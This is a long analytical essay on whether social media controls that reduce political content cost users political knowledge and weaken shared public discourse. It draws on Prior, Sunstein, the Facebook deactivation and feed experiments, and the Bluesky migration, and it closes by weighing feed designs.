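Through incidental exposure, people read news they would never have searched for, because reading one more post takes almost no effort. For example, someone who opens Instagram to look at her sister's holiday photos might also read that the council plans to close the library.

On some apps, people mostly come across news by accident. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets, found that most people on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok generally see news only when they are there for other reasons. Meta offers its politics setting on two of these apps, Facebook and Instagram. X and YouTube were the only networks that more than half of users considered a useful way to get news.

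A field experiment during the 2024 US elections suggests that people can learn from very small amounts of political content. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers had young adults follow different kinds of online creators, then tested their knowledge of current politics with multiple-choice questions. Following largely apolitical creators raised knowledge about half as much as following explicitly political ones, although the apolitical creators produced a quarter as much political content. Some of the learning may have come from using social media more, since even people who followed entirely non-political creators spent more time on YouTube.

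The participants who learned more did not necessarily think they were paying more attention to politics, so people may not notice when this learning stops.

### Prior's argument about media choice

American television once exposed huge numbers of viewers to news incidentally, because they had only three or four channels and often nothing else to watch at news time. Markus Prior, a political scientist at Princeton, describes this "captive" audience in *From Low Choice to High Choice*, a chapter of his book *Post-Broadcast Democracy*.

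In an earlier article, *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), Prior explained why people with little interest in politics watched the news. They first decided to watch television and only then looked for the programme they disliked least. Someone who preferred comedies would sit through the evening news if the other channels were showing news too, and would learn something from it. Cable and the internet let that person watch a comedy at any hour. Prior predicted that people who liked news would use the wider choice to learn more, while people who preferred entertainment would learn less. These opposite changes would also explain why average political knowledge had barely changed even though far more political information was available.

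He tested the idea with a survey of 2,358 Americans in 2002, 1,650 of whom answered again in 2003. They ranked their favourite kinds of programme from a list of ten and answered questions such as what office Condoleezza Rice held. Prior compared people with and without cable and home internet access, adjusting for their knowledge a year earlier, their education, their income and other traits. His coefficients imply these differences on the 15-question quiz in 2003:

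| Where the person ranked news | Share of people | Score with cable and internet, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | +1.1 |
| Second | 11% | +0.6 |
| Third | 14% | +0.2 |
| Fourth | 17% | −0.3 |
| Unranked, but not disliked | 50% | −0.7 |
| Disliked | 3% | −1.2 |

A taste for news made almost no difference to knowledge among people with neither cable nor home internet. Among people with both, those who liked news most knew about 27 percent more than those who disliked it. The gap between the most and least educated people was only about 9 percent. The individual coefficients are imprecise, so the exact point where the gains turn into losses is uncertain.

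Voting followed the same pattern. Among people who ranked news in their top three, having cable and internet was associated with a rise in the predicted chance of voting from about 65 to 82 percent. Among people who were indifferent to news or disliked it, having both was associated with a drop from about 69 to 64 percent.

Access to cable wasn't random, so the groups may have differed in ways that Prior couldn't measure. When he repeated the analysis on surveys from 1996 to 2000, cable again widened the gaps in knowledge and voting, but internet access widened only the gap in voting. In *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, a study of 18 democracies from 1995 to 2015, Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen call the general claim "disputed". *Raising the floor or closing the gap?* points out that gaps can persist even if everyone learns from the news, so a gap doesn't prove that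 anyone knows less. In Prior's estimates, though, knowledge did fall among people with little interest in news.

A ranked feed resembles broadcast television in that people choose to open the app and then read what it shows them. A politics slider lets them avoid the news and keep using the app, much as cable let viewers avoid the news and keep watching television. If Prior is right, many of the people who turn politics down learn little about it elsewhere. But the comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because a viewer in 1970 sat through a whole bulletin, while a feed may offer only a headline and a relative's opinion of it.

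### Experiments that removed posts or whole apps

Hunt Allcott and three other economists ran an early large experiment before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then randomly assigned some of them to do it. Those who deactivated knew less about the news and reported greater well-being. They also spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family.

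They also seemed less polarized, but Cunningham (2023) found that much of this result came from a single question, about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving Facebook brought people's opinions on policy issues closer together, by 0.10 SD, but did not significantly change affective polarization.

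A much larger test followed in 2020, as part of a set of election studies by academics and Meta. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Of these users, 27 percent were paid $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest were paid $25 to deactivate for one week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks without the app.

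In the same election season, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. A separate experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, also for three months.

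| Change | Knowledge | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook deactivated, 2018 | News knowledge fell | No significant change |
| Facebook deactivated, 2020 | News knowledge fell by 0.098 SD | No significant change |
| Instagram deactivated, 2020 | No significant change in overall knowledge | No significant change |
| Reshares removed from Facebook, 2020 | News knowledge fell by 0.07 SD | No significant change |
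| Chronological feed, 2020 | No significant change in political knowledge | No significant change |

The fall of 0.098 SD is less than a fifth of the 0.54 SD gap in news knowledge between people with and without a college degree in the same study. Facebook users who had deactivated their accounts were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. Allcott and colleagues note that an earlier experiment outside the United States also found that people who left Facebook knew less about the news.

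None of the 2020 experiments significantly changed turnout. For deactivation, Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and state voting records also showed no significant change. Other kinds of participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram. Most of the drop was in posting about politics and signing petitions online, which is unsurprising because these people had given up a place to do both.

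The 2020 experiment's result may differ from Prior's finding on turnout because the experiment removed one app for a few weeks before a presidential election that was hard to ignore, while Prior compared people who may have had cable or internet access for years. A slider could matter more in a local election that gets little coverage.

Knowledge changed even though feelings about the parties did not. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports one possible explanation, suggested by the X experiment's researchers, that an algorithm's early influence remains after it is switched off. An opinion of a party can last for years, but knowledge of current events needs constant renewal, because someone can't know about last Tuesday's court ruling unless she hears about it.

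### How far the results apply to a slider

Removing reshares or a whole app differs from reducing political content. Without reshares, people lose shared jokes as well as news, but still see political posts their friends wrote. Deactivation removes everything, including birthdays and neighbourhood groups. The chronological feeds contained more political content than the usual ones, so their lack of effect on knowledge is not evidence that people could see less of it and still know as much.

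The loss of knowledge from deactivating Facebook is roughly an upper limit on the loss from reducing political content, since people should miss less when they lose only part of a feed. The limit is only rough because people who leave Facebook can spend some of the time they save reading news, while someone who watches cooking videos in place of political content has no extra time.

The experiments were also much shorter than the years someone could leave a slider down. Cunningham notes that people in the 2020 feed experiments answered the main surveys after about six weeks of treatment on average, and that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content. Over years, small gaps in knowledge might build up, or they might stay small because most news soon stops mattering.

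The quizzes also mostly covered national stories. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, for example, took its headlines from the top political stories on Google News. A quiz on local news, such as school closures or a change of polling place, would be harder to write for a national sample, but it would test knowledge of news that people are more likely to miss.

### Feeds that teach little or mislead

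By some measures, social media feeds contain too little news to teach people much. *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* cites estimates that news makes up 1.4 percent of Facebook's feed and that about 1 in 300 clicks from social media to other sites goes to substantive news.

These figures make large losses unlikely, but they don't rule out a loss. At 1.4 percent, someone who sees 200 posts a day still sees about three news posts, or roughly a thousand a year. People can also learn from a headline without clicking on it. The share was higher during the 2020 campaign, when political news made up about 6 percent of what the comparison group saw on Facebook, according to Cunningham's summary. The deactivation experiments are better evidence than these counts because they measured what people knew.

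A more serious reply is that feeds also spread falsehoods. In 2020, people who left Facebook were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast or that Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father took bribes. Their ability to tell true statements from misinformation improved by 0.042 SD, though that estimate was not statistically significant by the study's test. When Allcott and colleagues combined this measure with news knowledge and knowledge of the candidates' positions, the combined score fell by only 0.033 SD, which was also not significant.

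Averaging the scores hides a trade-off. A voter who sees neither the news of a judge's appointment nor a false story about stolen votes may be better informed overall, even though she knows fewer facts. A topic control reduces both kinds of post because both are political. The trade-off could be worse for people who use such a control than for those who left Facebook, because Meta's harsher test of 2021–22 cut the reach of established outlets more than that of less trusted ones. A filter for false claims would address this problem more directly than a politics slider.

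### Whether people find the news elsewhere

The 2020 deactivation experiment suggests that people replace little of the news they lose when they leave a platform. Among participants who let the researchers record their app use, the comparison group spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook. People who left Facebook spent about eight more minutes on other social apps, two on Instagram and one on news apps. People who left Instagram spent almost no extra time on news apps.

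Participants even reported getting less political information from television and online news outlets. Across all sources, they got political information about one fewer time a week by their own count, down from an average of 26. Before leaving Facebook, they had probably counted some television reports and articles that they saw there. They may also have paid less attention to politics after leaving, or misremembered.

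These people left Facebook because researchers paid them, not because of politics. Someone who turns a slider down because she already reads a newspaper every morning still has a source of news, but someone who turns it down because she wants less news has no reason to look for it elsewhere. Prior's argument is mainly about the second kind of person.

### Avoiding the news on purpose

In the Reuters Institute survey, 42 percent of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, compared with 29 percent in 2017. The share avoiding news was 60 percent or more in Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey. It rose by nine percentage points in a year in Norway and by seven in Denmark, possibly because the dispute over Greenland was at its height during the survey. The share of people who said they were very or extremely interested in news fell from 59 percent in 2021 to just under 46 percent in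 2026.

Many of these people would presumably use a politics slider, and they may have good reasons. Someone with an anxiety disorder, for example, has no public duty to read war reports every day. The well-being gains from leaving Facebook, often cited in support of avoidance, come from giving up everything on the app, including comparisons with other people's holidays, so they can't show how much seeing less politics helped. The experiment that added news to people's feeds provides somewhat closer evidence. The added news made their reported experiences slightly worse without improving their knowledge.

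Prior took the conflict between freedom and knowledge seriously. He quoted the economist Anthony Downs, who thought that the loss of freedom from forcing people to acquire information would probably outweigh the benefit of better-informed voters. This is a strong argument against taking the slider away, but a weaker one for a default that shows everyone less politics, because those users haven't chosen to know less.

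A user who wants relief from politics can also miss less news by snoozing the topic for a week, as Substack suggests, or by turning it down and reading one short news summary a day. The summary lets them learn a little on purpose instead of by accident, but it requires a habit that many people who avoid the news don't have.

### Who has the most to lose

The loss depends mainly on how likely someone is to hear the same news another way. Let *a* be the chance that a person hears about a story outside the feed, *f* the chance that she sees it in the feed at the normal setting, and *g* the chance that she sees it there after turning politics down. If the two routes are independent, then

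*fall in the chance of hearing about the story = (1 − a)(f − g)*

Suppose that turning the slider down cuts the chance of seeing a story in the feed from 40 to 10 percent. The other chances here are also invented:

| Person and story | Chance of hearing it elsewhere | Chance of hearing it at all, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper reader, national headline | 95% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Newspaper reader, local decision | 60% | 76% | 64% |
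| Feed is the main source, national headline | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| Feed is the main source, local decision | 5% | 43% | 14.5% |

The same setting barely changes the newspaper reader's chance of hearing about a national headline, but it cuts the other person's chance of hearing about a local decision by two-thirds. An experiment that averages over both people and tests only knowledge of national headlines will find a small effect.

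More people are relying on feeds for news. The Reuters Institute found that 30 percent of people now call social media and video networks their main source of news, up from 22 percent five years ago. For 12 percent they are the only source, twice the share in 2020. Many in this smaller group have in effect stopped following the news and depend heavily on occasionally coming across it while doing other things online.

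Young adults are the most at risk of losing political knowledge, because more than half of people aged 18 to 24 say their main source of news is social media, video networks or AI chatbots. They are also unlikely to have an old news habit to return to. Among those who hadn't read a newspaper in the past week, 56 percent had never read one regularly. Older people's Facebook feeds may have more politics for a slider to remove, but people aged 45 and over would probably lose less knowledge because television is still their main source of news.

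People who choose the slider could lose more or less knowledge than average. Those who dislike news and have no other source would lose the most from each story they missed. But some of them already scroll past political posts, so the slider would remove little that they would have read. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to offer the slider to randomly chosen users, record each person's other news sources beforehand, and include questions about local issues in the quiz.

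Designers could protect some of this knowledge without waiting for the result. When Facebook first reduced political content in 2021, it exempted posts from official government agencies. A slider could also exempt posts about voting deadlines, polling places and public meetings, which few people have in mind when they ask for less politics.

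## Are shared platforms healthier than fragmented ones?

A user who reduces political content in her feed may lose little by missing a story, but her neighbours can no longer discuss it with her. The case for shared platforms is that many such small losses add up to a loss for the public. This argument is convincing about what a democracy needs, but less convincing about whether Facebook or X ever provided it. A politics slider also directly causes only one of the kinds of fragmentation that worry people.

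### The argument for a common feed

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the classic case for shared media in his book *Republic.com* (2001) and updated it for social media in *#Republic* (2017). In a shorter version, *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), he asks readers to imagine that everyone could design their own media completely. One person would get football in the morning and comedies at night, and another would get only news that suited conservatives. He calls this personalized media the "Daily Me", a term from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT.

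Applied to a politics slider, the argument has four premises:

1. Self-government needs common facts, and encounters that people did not choose.
2. Shared platforms supply both.
3. Individual controls take them away.
4. Each user ignores the cost to everyone else.

If all four are true, a slider could please every person who uses it and still leave the public worse off.

Sunstein explains the value of unchosen encounters by comparing the media to a public street. American constitutional law requires governments to keep streets and parks open to speakers, including those passers-by would rather avoid. A protester can therefore reach people who would never have gone to hear her, and can stand outside the legislature she is criticizing. Newspapers and the evening news create similar encounters across a whole country. For example, a reader looking for the sports results also sees a headline about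 the minimum wage.

He values common experiences because they give strangers something to talk about and help them see each other as fellow citizens. When millions of people learn of a disaster at the same time, many of them send money.

He also worries about group polarization, in which like-minded people tend to become more extreme after discussing an issue because they mostly hear arguments for the side they already favoured and adjust their views to fit in. Group polarization is a good reason to worry about a forum for angry partisans, but it has little to do with someone who watches cookery videos instead of political content.

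The premise that people overlook how their choices affect others comes from economics. *Solidarity in Consumption* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 2000) discusses "solidarity goods", which are worth more to each person when more people enjoy them. People watch a televised presidential debate, for example, partly because everyone else will be talking about it. People sometimes have trouble coordinating on such goods without help. Someone deciding whether to see less election news thinks about her own enjoyment and has no particular reason to consider the colleague who would have liked to argue about the debate with her.

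### Losing the ability to compare

*Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) describes how targeting can weaken advertising regulation, which has long relied on complaints. These complaints often come from bystanders who recognize a danger to someone else. A financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report an advertisement that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies. They can do this with a printed newspaper because every reader sees the same page, but online they may never see the advertisement.

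Milano and colleagues call this lack of shared context epistemic fragmentation and argue that it also affects other personalized content. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* illustrates it with a seminar room, where everyone hears the same talk and knows who else is listening. Someone watching a video that YouTube recommended doesn't know who else is watching it.

Epistemic fragmentation occurs when people cannot find out what others see, whereas in a filter bubble a person sees too narrow a range of views. Someone with a varied feed can still have no idea what her neighbours see. Even two people with identical feeds are fragmented if neither can find out that their feeds match.

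Ranked feeds were already hidden from other users before sliders were added, so removing the slider would not let people compare what they see. This weakens the case against sliders. But a slider can reduce the number of people who see political posts aimed at others. Suppose a council candidate promises pensioners he will save the library and promises a group of developers he will sell the building. A resident who sees both posts can expose him, but fewer residents will see both if many have turned politics down.

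### Three ways for an audience to split

People can lose a common audience in at least three ways:

| Split between | Example | Does a politics slider cause it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| People who see politics and people who don't | One neighbour follows the budget debate and the other sees recipes | Yes |
| Political sides | Both follow the debate, but through sources that agree with them | No |
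| Platforms | One neighbour uses X and the other uses Bluesky | No |

The first two call for different evidence, though Sunstein's essay moves between them, from football fans to armed militias, as if they were the same problem. Most research on echo chambers concerns the split between political sides, but a topic control reduces posts from both sides. Other controls could widen that split. In one simulation, a feed built from users' ratings of individual posts removed much of what the other side had written.

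A politics slider could still affect the other two splits indirectly, depending on who uses it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users are moderates and 40 are strong partisans, and that half of the moderates turn politics down. Partisans then make up 40 of the remaining 70, or 57 percent of the audience for politics. Anyone who writes for that audience has more reason to please partisans, and people who left their sliders alone may find political discussion more extreme. But a slider might also keep some people on a shared platform they would otherwise have left, and neither effect has been measured.

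### How quickly the common audience shrinks

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a slider could reduce common exposure. Suppose that everyone has a 60 percent chance of seeing a major story in their feed. If those chances are independent, two randomly chosen users will both see it 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Now suppose that a share *s* of users turn politics down, which cuts their chance to 10 percent. Then

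*chance that two random users both see the story = (0.6(1 − s) + 0.1s)²*

| Share who turn politics down | Average chance of seeing the story | Chance that two random users both see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 55% | 30% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 23% |
| 50% | 35% | 12% |
| Everyone | 10% | 1% |

When half of users turn politics down, the number who see the story falls by about two-fifths, but the number of pairs who could discuss it falls by two-thirds. The loss comes from pairs in which at least one person used the slider, since two people who left it alone are as likely as before to have both seen the story.

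The example also shows how much of the loss falls on other people. Suppose one user lives in a town with 1,000 others, all at the normal setting. On average, she could discuss the story with 360 of them, since both people must have seen it. After she turns politics down, that number falls to 60. She loses 300 possible conversations, and because each conversation has two sides, the other residents also lose 300 between them, though each loses too little to notice.

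These figures assume that people hear news only from one feed. If everyone also has an independent 50 percent chance of hearing the story elsewhere, the chance that two people both know it falls from 64 to 46 percent when half of users turn politics down. If the chance of hearing it elsewhere is 95 percent, as it might be for an election result, the fall is only from 96 to 94 percent. The slider therefore threatens common knowledge of local and mid-sized stories much more than of the biggest ones.

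How much fragmentation matters depends on what the shared audience is for. Donations to a disaster appeal might fall roughly in line with the number of people who see it. Exposing a dishonest candidate may take only one alert resident and a newspaper willing to print what she found. Conversations at work lose the most, because both people need to have seen the same story.

### How much common ground there was to lose

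In 2016 Facebook said that a news feed should be "subjective, personal and unique", according to The Economist's *Social media* (2017), a review of *#Republic*. Two friends who opened the app at the same moment could see entirely different posts, so a starting figure of 60 percent for a single story is probably too high.

People also did not see both political sides equally. Nyhan and colleagues examined what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020, classifying friends, pages and groups by their estimated political leaning. The median user got 50.4 percent of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning.

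Extreme isolation was less common than popular accounts of echo chambers suggest. About a fifth of users (20.6 percent) got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, but only 32.2 percent got at least a quarter from sources on the other side. These figures classify posts by the politics of their source, not by their content, so a conservative's holiday photos count as like-minded content for her conservative friends.

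Audiences were also partly divided in the age of mass media. Sunstein himself points out that the most popular television programmes among Black and white Americans barely overlapped around 2001. More than half of the top ten among Black viewers were among the ten least popular with white viewers.

Michael Schudson, a historian of journalism, thought Sunstein had exaggerated how much common experience comes from the media. In *Shaking Hands*, he argued that people share schools, holidays, sports, illness and the fear of death, and that these common experiences let them discuss public problems. He also thought it had once been much easier for Democrats to isolate themselves from Republicans, and Protestants from Catholics.

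Schudson's point is a useful corrective, but his claim that "we do not live very much of our lives through the media" is now hardly true of young adults who spend five hours a day on social media. People also can't learn from their shared experience of hospitals that the government plans to close one.

Sunstein himself accepted in *#Republic* that "most people do not consume news in a partisan way", as a Richmond Fed review of the book notes. He also told an interviewer for Harvard Law School that he wouldn't say people are now more isolated from diversity than before, although many like to isolate themselves. These concessions leave his argument about what democracy needs intact, but they make the claim that shared platforms were providing it look much weaker.

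### Whether contact with the other side helps

The largest test found no sign that mixing political sides makes people less hostile. Mixing should help if splitting into sides makes people more hostile. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the Facebook feeds of a random half of participants. The analysis covers 23,377 people.

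Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 percent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. The treated group also saw slightly less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that had repeatedly spread misinformation. The treatment did not significantly change any of the eight main measures of political attitudes, which included affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction.

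One reason may be that most of the posts that filled the gap did not come from the other side. The share of posts from the other side rose by about 7 percentage points, from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, while the share from sources that leaned neither way rose by about 10. People also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. Three months around a bitter election is also a short and difficult period in which to undo habits built up over years. The researchers add that removing like-minded posts might not reduce polarization by as much as adding them would increase it.

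*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that added opposing news directly. In early 2018, Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets, and about half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. The new posts changed which news sites people visited. People offered outlets from the other side ended up less hostile to the opposing party than people offered outlets from their own side, but the offers did not detectably change opinions on political issues.

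The effect was small. Levy (2024), in a presentation with the same title, puts the difference in the thermometer gap at 0.58 degrees for everyone who received an offer and 0.96 degrees for those who accepted. He estimates that a feed with equal numbers of posts from friendly and opposing outlets would narrow the gap by 3.94 degrees. This estimate assumes that each extra opposing post has the same effect as the last, even though only 17 percent of the posts participants normally saw from these outlets came from the opposing side. People who were offered agreeable news may also have become more hostile, which would account for part of the difference.

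Levy's experiment also showed that Facebook's ranking caused some of the separation between political sides. Even when people subscribed to an outlet from the other side, the algorithm was less likely to show them that outlet's posts than posts from a subscribed outlet that shared their views.

In 2022, the social scientist Petter Törnberg argued that social media can polarize people by connecting them. In local life, disagreements tend to cut across each other. Two neighbours may vote for different parties but agree about the new bypass and support the same football team. When national platforms connect people with strangers far outside their communities, people gradually line up with their party on everything, and the local differences that had softened the conflict disappear. In Törnberg's computer model, this happened even though each interaction made the two people involved more alike.

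A model can show only that such a process is possible, not how much of today's polarization it explains. The argument also supports sliders less than it might seem to, because a platform used only by one party's supporters would still connect strangers across the country and encourage them to agree on everything. Splitting up a national platform would therefore not bring back contact with neighbours or attention to local issues such as the bypass. A feed with more local content would be a more natural remedy.

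Törnberg and Levy may both be right, because they describe different kinds of contact. A news report from an opposing outlet can explain how the other side thinks, which an angry reply from a stranger rarely does. Milli and colleagues found that the political tweets Twitter's algorithm selected made readers feel worse about their opponents. A shared platform can provide either kind of contact, so the amount of contact is a poor measure of the platform's health.

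### What people choose when someone asks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in reply to Sunstein that whether people use their choices to avoid opposing views is an empirical question. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, tested this in early 2025 with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. They compared the news pages these users followed with the mix they called ideal.

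On average, people followed pages that were more partisan and less reliable than they wanted. The gap in partisanship was about as large as the one between MSNBC and *The New York Times*. Most had not chosen their pages very carefully. Seventy-two percent said they typically followed a page because someone had shared its content or Facebook had recommended it, and 70 percent couldn't remember the last news page they had followed.

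The researchers then showed some participants a simple menu of 12 outlets they did not follow, from across the political spectrum, and up to 12 that they did, each with a button to follow or unfollow. Nobody encouraged them to change anything, but 71 percent did. The pages they followed became 0.24 SD less partisan, and the share of pages from the other side more than tripled. Both Democrats and Republicans moved in this direction. Four weeks later, the changes had largely lasted, and people had unfollowed only 5 percent of the pages they had added.

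People who received only ratings of how reliable various outlets were added almost no pages (an average of 0.09), compared with an average of 1.90 among those who received only the menu. Combining the ratings with the menu made people's selections more reliable as well as less partisan.

This is the best evidence against the premise that individual controls remove common ground, because people given an easy choice at a calm moment moved closer to the other side's news. It seems to conflict with the result from the simulated feed, which followed people's ratings of single tweets and removed posts from the other side. The results may differ because a liberal who follows *The Wall Street Journal* is agreeing to see occasional reports from a respectable source, while one who rates a tweet is deciding whether she enjoyed that particular post by an opponent. If so, controls that let people choose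 sources would separate the two sides less than controls that learn from reactions to posts.

One reason for caution is that whoever writes such a menu has considerable influence. The menu included only outlets of medium or high reliability, and in the following month only 6.3 percent of people in the menu-only group added a news outlet that wasn't on it. Braghieri and colleagues checked that people were not choosing at random, which would have produced a different result, or simply trying to please the researchers. They did not measure whether participants became less hostile to the other party. Everyone in the study already followed at least one news page, so the results don't show what someone who is tired of all news would choose.

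### Leaving X for Bluesky

The clearest recent case of users splitting between platforms had little to do with controls on political content. In York University's *Online platforms risk becoming ideological echo chambers that undermine meaningful dialogue*, doctoral student Alexander Martin says left-leaning users left X for Bluesky because of hate speech, bots and Elon Musk's politics. He says Bluesky's traffic rose by 500 percent after the 2024 US election. He fears the move has deepened the divide, since right-leaning users mostly stayed on X.

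Bluesky's chief executive, Toni Schneider, has acknowledged that the network became a left-leaning echo chamber, according to The Desk's *Bluesky CEO wants to break social platform's progressive reputation* (2026). In August 2026, about 182,700 users were blocking Vice President J.D. Vance, and 54,500 were blocking the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, who is not on the far right. Those numbers are small for a network with millions of users, but they suggest that newcomers with different politics can expect a poor welcome.

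Political discussion remains extremely popular on Bluesky, and the company has been recruiting sports leagues and sports writers to balance it. Users who moved there from X used to have hostile encounters with political opponents, and now they rarely encounter opponents at all. A politics slider on X would not have suited most of them, since they wanted to keep talking about politics. A good hostility control might have persuaded some to stay, although it could not have changed who owned the company.

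It is harder to say whether the move harmed public debate. Someone who left X lost contact with conservatives, but also stopped seeing a feed that rewarded replies and therefore encouraged arguments. Comparing people who left with people who stayed would not settle the question, because people chose for themselves whether to leave.

Bluesky also shows that communities can have different moderation rules and still talk to each other. Its open protocol lets outside groups label posts and run their own moderation. Blacksky, a network designed around the needs of Black users, has its own policies, but The Desk notes that its users can still talk to people on Bluesky. If the large platforms worked this way, users could leave a platform whose owner they disliked and still keep in touch with the people they knew there.

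### What choice protects

The strongest reason to let people adjust their feeds is that their attention belongs to them. Sunstein largely agrees. He opposes punishing anyone for refusing to listen, and he values "enclaves" where people whose views would otherwise go unheard, such as people with disabilities, can develop their ideas among themselves. He objects only if they stay there too long, which doesn't apply to a nurse who reduces political content after a night shift.

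Choice also limits the power of a shared platform's owner. Sunstein's ideal relied on many newspapers, magazines and broadcasters, each with its own editors. A single ranked feed gives one company influence over what millions of people see in common. X's algorithmic feed shifted users' political opinions, and re-elected Italian members of parliament lost most of their views per post after Meta reduced political content.

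A slider gives users only limited independence from the platform, which still decides which posts count as political and what the default setting shows. Real independence would require letting users choose between ranking systems run by different organizations, as on Bluesky.

People are free to reduce the political content in their feeds, but their choices can still harm others, just as drivers who choose their own routes still cause traffic jams. If the harm from one person's choice is small and hard to trace, that is a better reason to design the control carefully than to remove it.

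### Designs that keep some of the audience together

Several designs are meant to give users relief from political content while preserving some common exposure. The table applies the earlier example to some of them. It assumes that half of users adopt the control and that the rest still have a 60 percent chance of seeing a major story. The figures for the individual designs are invented.

| Design | Adopters' chance of seeing the story | Chance that two random users both see it |
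|---|---|---|
| Permanent politics slider | 10% | 12% |
| Politics slider with a minimum of major news | 30% | 20% |
| One-week snooze, used one week in four at scattered times | 10% during the snooze, 60% otherwise | 29% |
| Hostility control only | 50% | 30% |

**Controlling only tone** leaves users with the most in common in this example, because a story usually reaches people through several posts and only some of them are hostile. It also fits Sunstein's comparison with the street. American law lets governments place reasonable limits on the time, place and manner of speech, so nobody has a right to complain about the defence budget through a loudspeaker at midnight. A hostility control limits the manner of speech, while a topic control is closer to removing every protester from the street. The comparison is imperfect, since users who mute hostile posts in their own feeds restrict nobody's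 rights.

**A minimum of election news** would help most with moderately important stories that people are unlikely to hear elsewhere. In 2001, Sunstein proposed a gentler version, in which the most popular websites would link to serious discussion of public issues and users could choose whether to click. He called this a "public sidewalk". Deciding what belongs in the minimum is difficult. Polling dates and certified results are easy cases, but including "major political news" gives the platform back the editorial power that the slider was supposed to limit. The experiment that added news to people's feeds suggests that users may also resent a minimum.

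Time-limited snoozes do surprisingly well if people take them at different times, because only an eighth of users are snoozing politics at any moment. But people are likely to want a break at the same time. If every adopter snoozes politics in the week before an election, when common knowledge matters most, the figure for that week is 12 percent, the same as with a permanent slider.

Bridging could create common ground rather than just protect it, though its measured effects on polarization so far are small. It may also favour subjects on which people agree easily. Sunstein notes that the antislavery and civil rights movements were extreme in their time. A feed that ranks posts by approval from both sides would probably have ranked theirs low. A bridging feed should therefore leave some room for speakers whom the majority does not yet want to hear.

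**Regular check-ups**, based on the menu that Braghieri and colleagues tested, would address the split between political sides. Once a year, a platform could show people the news sources they follow alongside some they don't. The same page could include the politics setting, so that someone who turned politics down in a bad week would have a chance to reconsider.

All of these designs change what people see, but addressing epistemic fragmentation also requires a way for people to find out what others see. Milano and colleagues suggest coarser targeting, limits on the share of advertisements that a company may target, a ban on targeting, or new public tools for comparing what different groups receive. They point to the Citizen Browser, a project in which The Markup arranged to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. Facebook moved to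 shut it down, citing privacy.

A platform could apply the same idea to its slider at little cost by letting users preview their feed at the standard setting. It could also publish the most widely seen political posts for each setting and region, without naming anyone who saw them. Residents who had turned politics down could still find out that a candidate had promised voters in one part of town to save the library and voters in another to sell it.
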